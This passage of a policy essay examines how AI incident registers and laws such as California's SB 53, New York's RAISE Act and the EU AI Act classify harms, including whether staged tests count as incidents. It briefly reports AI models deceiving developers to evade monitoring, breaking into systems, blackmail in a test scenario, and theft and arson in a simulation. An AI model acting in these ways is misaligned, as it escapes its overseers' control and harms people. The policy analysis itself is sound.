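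It therefore makes sense to log tests in their own category, outside the totals for harm. Similarly, airlines don't count a flight simulator crash as a near miss, but their trainers will want to know if every pilot crashes at the same point. Registers can use the OECD's hazard category for tests, provided the entry records that the event was a test and what the designers did to provoke the behaviour. Gomez and colleagues' scheme has a similar middle outcome, an "alert", for cases that reveal a wider risk but don't need an emergency response.

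### Crime words in California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, regulates the companies that train the largest AI models. It uses crime words in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. In that incident, the model must also be giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in certain harmful ways.

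The crime words appear in the part about acting without oversight, which covers cyberattacks and conduct that, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. Arson is not on the list, although setting a fire that killed people might qualify as murder.

This wording avoids the problem that a model isn't a person who can commit an offence. The clause doesn't make the model a criminal, and the law can apply to a developer without anyone deciding whether its model has a mind. Developers must report certain events to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California has used the names of familiar crimes to describe harms that companies must plan for, so it would be wrong to write that the state "recognises murder by AI".

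Anyone choosing a label can use the same device and ask whether the label would fit a human who had sent the same commands to the same systems. A player who used Emergence World's own theft command would not be a thief in law, and one who burned its library would not be an arsonist. The check rules out both labels without any theory of what goes on inside a model. A human who copied hundreds of rows from a real company's database would be much more likely to have broken the law.

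### What the device leaves open

SB 53's definitions don't specify what state of mind to assume for the imaginary human, and that assumption can determine whether the clause applies.

The classification depends on why the model acted, even when the harm is the same. Suppose a hospital lets a model set drug doses without supervision, and it kills 60 patients through a calculation error. A human who made that mistake honestly would not be a murderer. They might be guilty of manslaughter if they had been careless enough, but manslaughter isn't on the list. If the model had instead given the wrong doses to free up beds, the human equivalent would be murder.

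Assuming that the imaginary human had whatever guilty mind the crime requires would make the clause easy to apply, but it would also turn every mistaken bank transfer into theft, which can't be what the words mean. Giving the human the same knowledge and aims as the model is more faithful to criminal law, but then someone has to find out what the model knew and aimed at, which is the problem the wording seemed to avoid.

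A more practical approach is to ask what a jury would infer about a human who had left the same record. Juries can't observe intent directly either, but they regularly infer it from preparation, concealment and persistence. The weakness is that the record includes the model's own commentary, which may be unreliable. Unlike juries, however, testers can rerun the scenario.

The gap is narrower than it may seem, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to plan for foreseeable risks, and a sensible plan would cover both hospital cases. The law also lists cyberattacks without comparing them to a human crime. Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, whatever crime it resembles, though it is debatable whether a calculation error is a loss of control. Still, a legislature that copies the law's comparison to human crimes could close most of the gap by stating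 which mental element to assume, or by listing results such as death and loss of property instead of crimes.

### Deception, but not in a test designed for it

SB 53 also lists four kinds of "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report within 15 days. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Gomez and colleagues identify this as the only trigger in SB 53 or the EU's AI Act that clearly applies without confirmed harm.

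The law is right to separate tests from incidents, much as a good register would. Otherwise, a company might have to report its own successful red-team scenarios as safety incidents, and would have a reason to run fewer of them. The results can still become public, because the largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception. A capture-the-flag exercise measures hacking skill, so if a model deceived its developer during one, the developer could not easily argue that the exclusion applied.

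Anthropic's four break-ins probably don't meet any of the definitions. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries and nothing close to a billion dollars of damage, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. Many people would still call the break-ins serious. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point with an imagined breach that affects 10,000 users and falls below both of SB 53's thresholds. An event can therefore do real harm without being a critical safety incident under California law.

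### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White (2026) summarise the clause as covering cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault or theft if a human had committed it. Their summary doesn't mention extortion, so anyone applying the law to blackmail would need to check the statute. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under the Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

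The EU's AI Act doesn't use crime words for this purpose. Perset and Aranda reproduce its definition of a "serious incident" as the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
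- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU rule, the hospital deaths would count whether the model had miscalculated or meant to kill, and one death would be enough. In this respect the rule is better than California's, because investigators can establish a death long before they agree on a motive. But Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer applying the rule can't easily tell from its data whether a fundamental right has been infringed. The same question could arise over the stolen database rows in the Anthropic case if they included Europeans' personal details.

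The EU list also omits harm to "communities", a term that both of the OECD monitor's Emergence World entries rely on. A coder using the EU definition would have had even less reason to call the simulation an incident.

### How staged tests reach lawmakers

SB 53 partly shows how research reaches the law. In its findings, the legislature cites testimony from its own hearings and an expert report the governor commissioned. It says both reflect advances in what AI models can do, but does not mention any particular test.

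A press release on the California State Senate website quotes the expert report more fully. According to the passage, evidence of "loss of control concerns" had grown since March 2025, and AI companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps". The passage doesn't mention blackmail or a fictional executive, and it doesn't use any crime word for a model's actions. It is also about what models can do, whereas the blackmail scenario tested what they tend to do.

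A legislator can't tell from the phrase "loss of control concerns" whether the evidence came from a staged scenario, a skills test or ordinary use, and each supports a different conclusion. But the restrained wording avoids presenting a test as a crime, and the exclusion for evaluations shows that the bill's drafters had thought about the difference.

The OECD monitor's stated purpose is to provide evidence for policy discussions. Its entries are vivid, short and easy to cite, so a simulated death could be mistaken for a real one. For example, a briefing for a parliamentary committee could accurately state that an OECD database lists an AI incident involving Grok with the harm type "Physical (death)". Before writing this, the drafter should trace the entry through the news articles to the study, where the dead are ten characters in a program.
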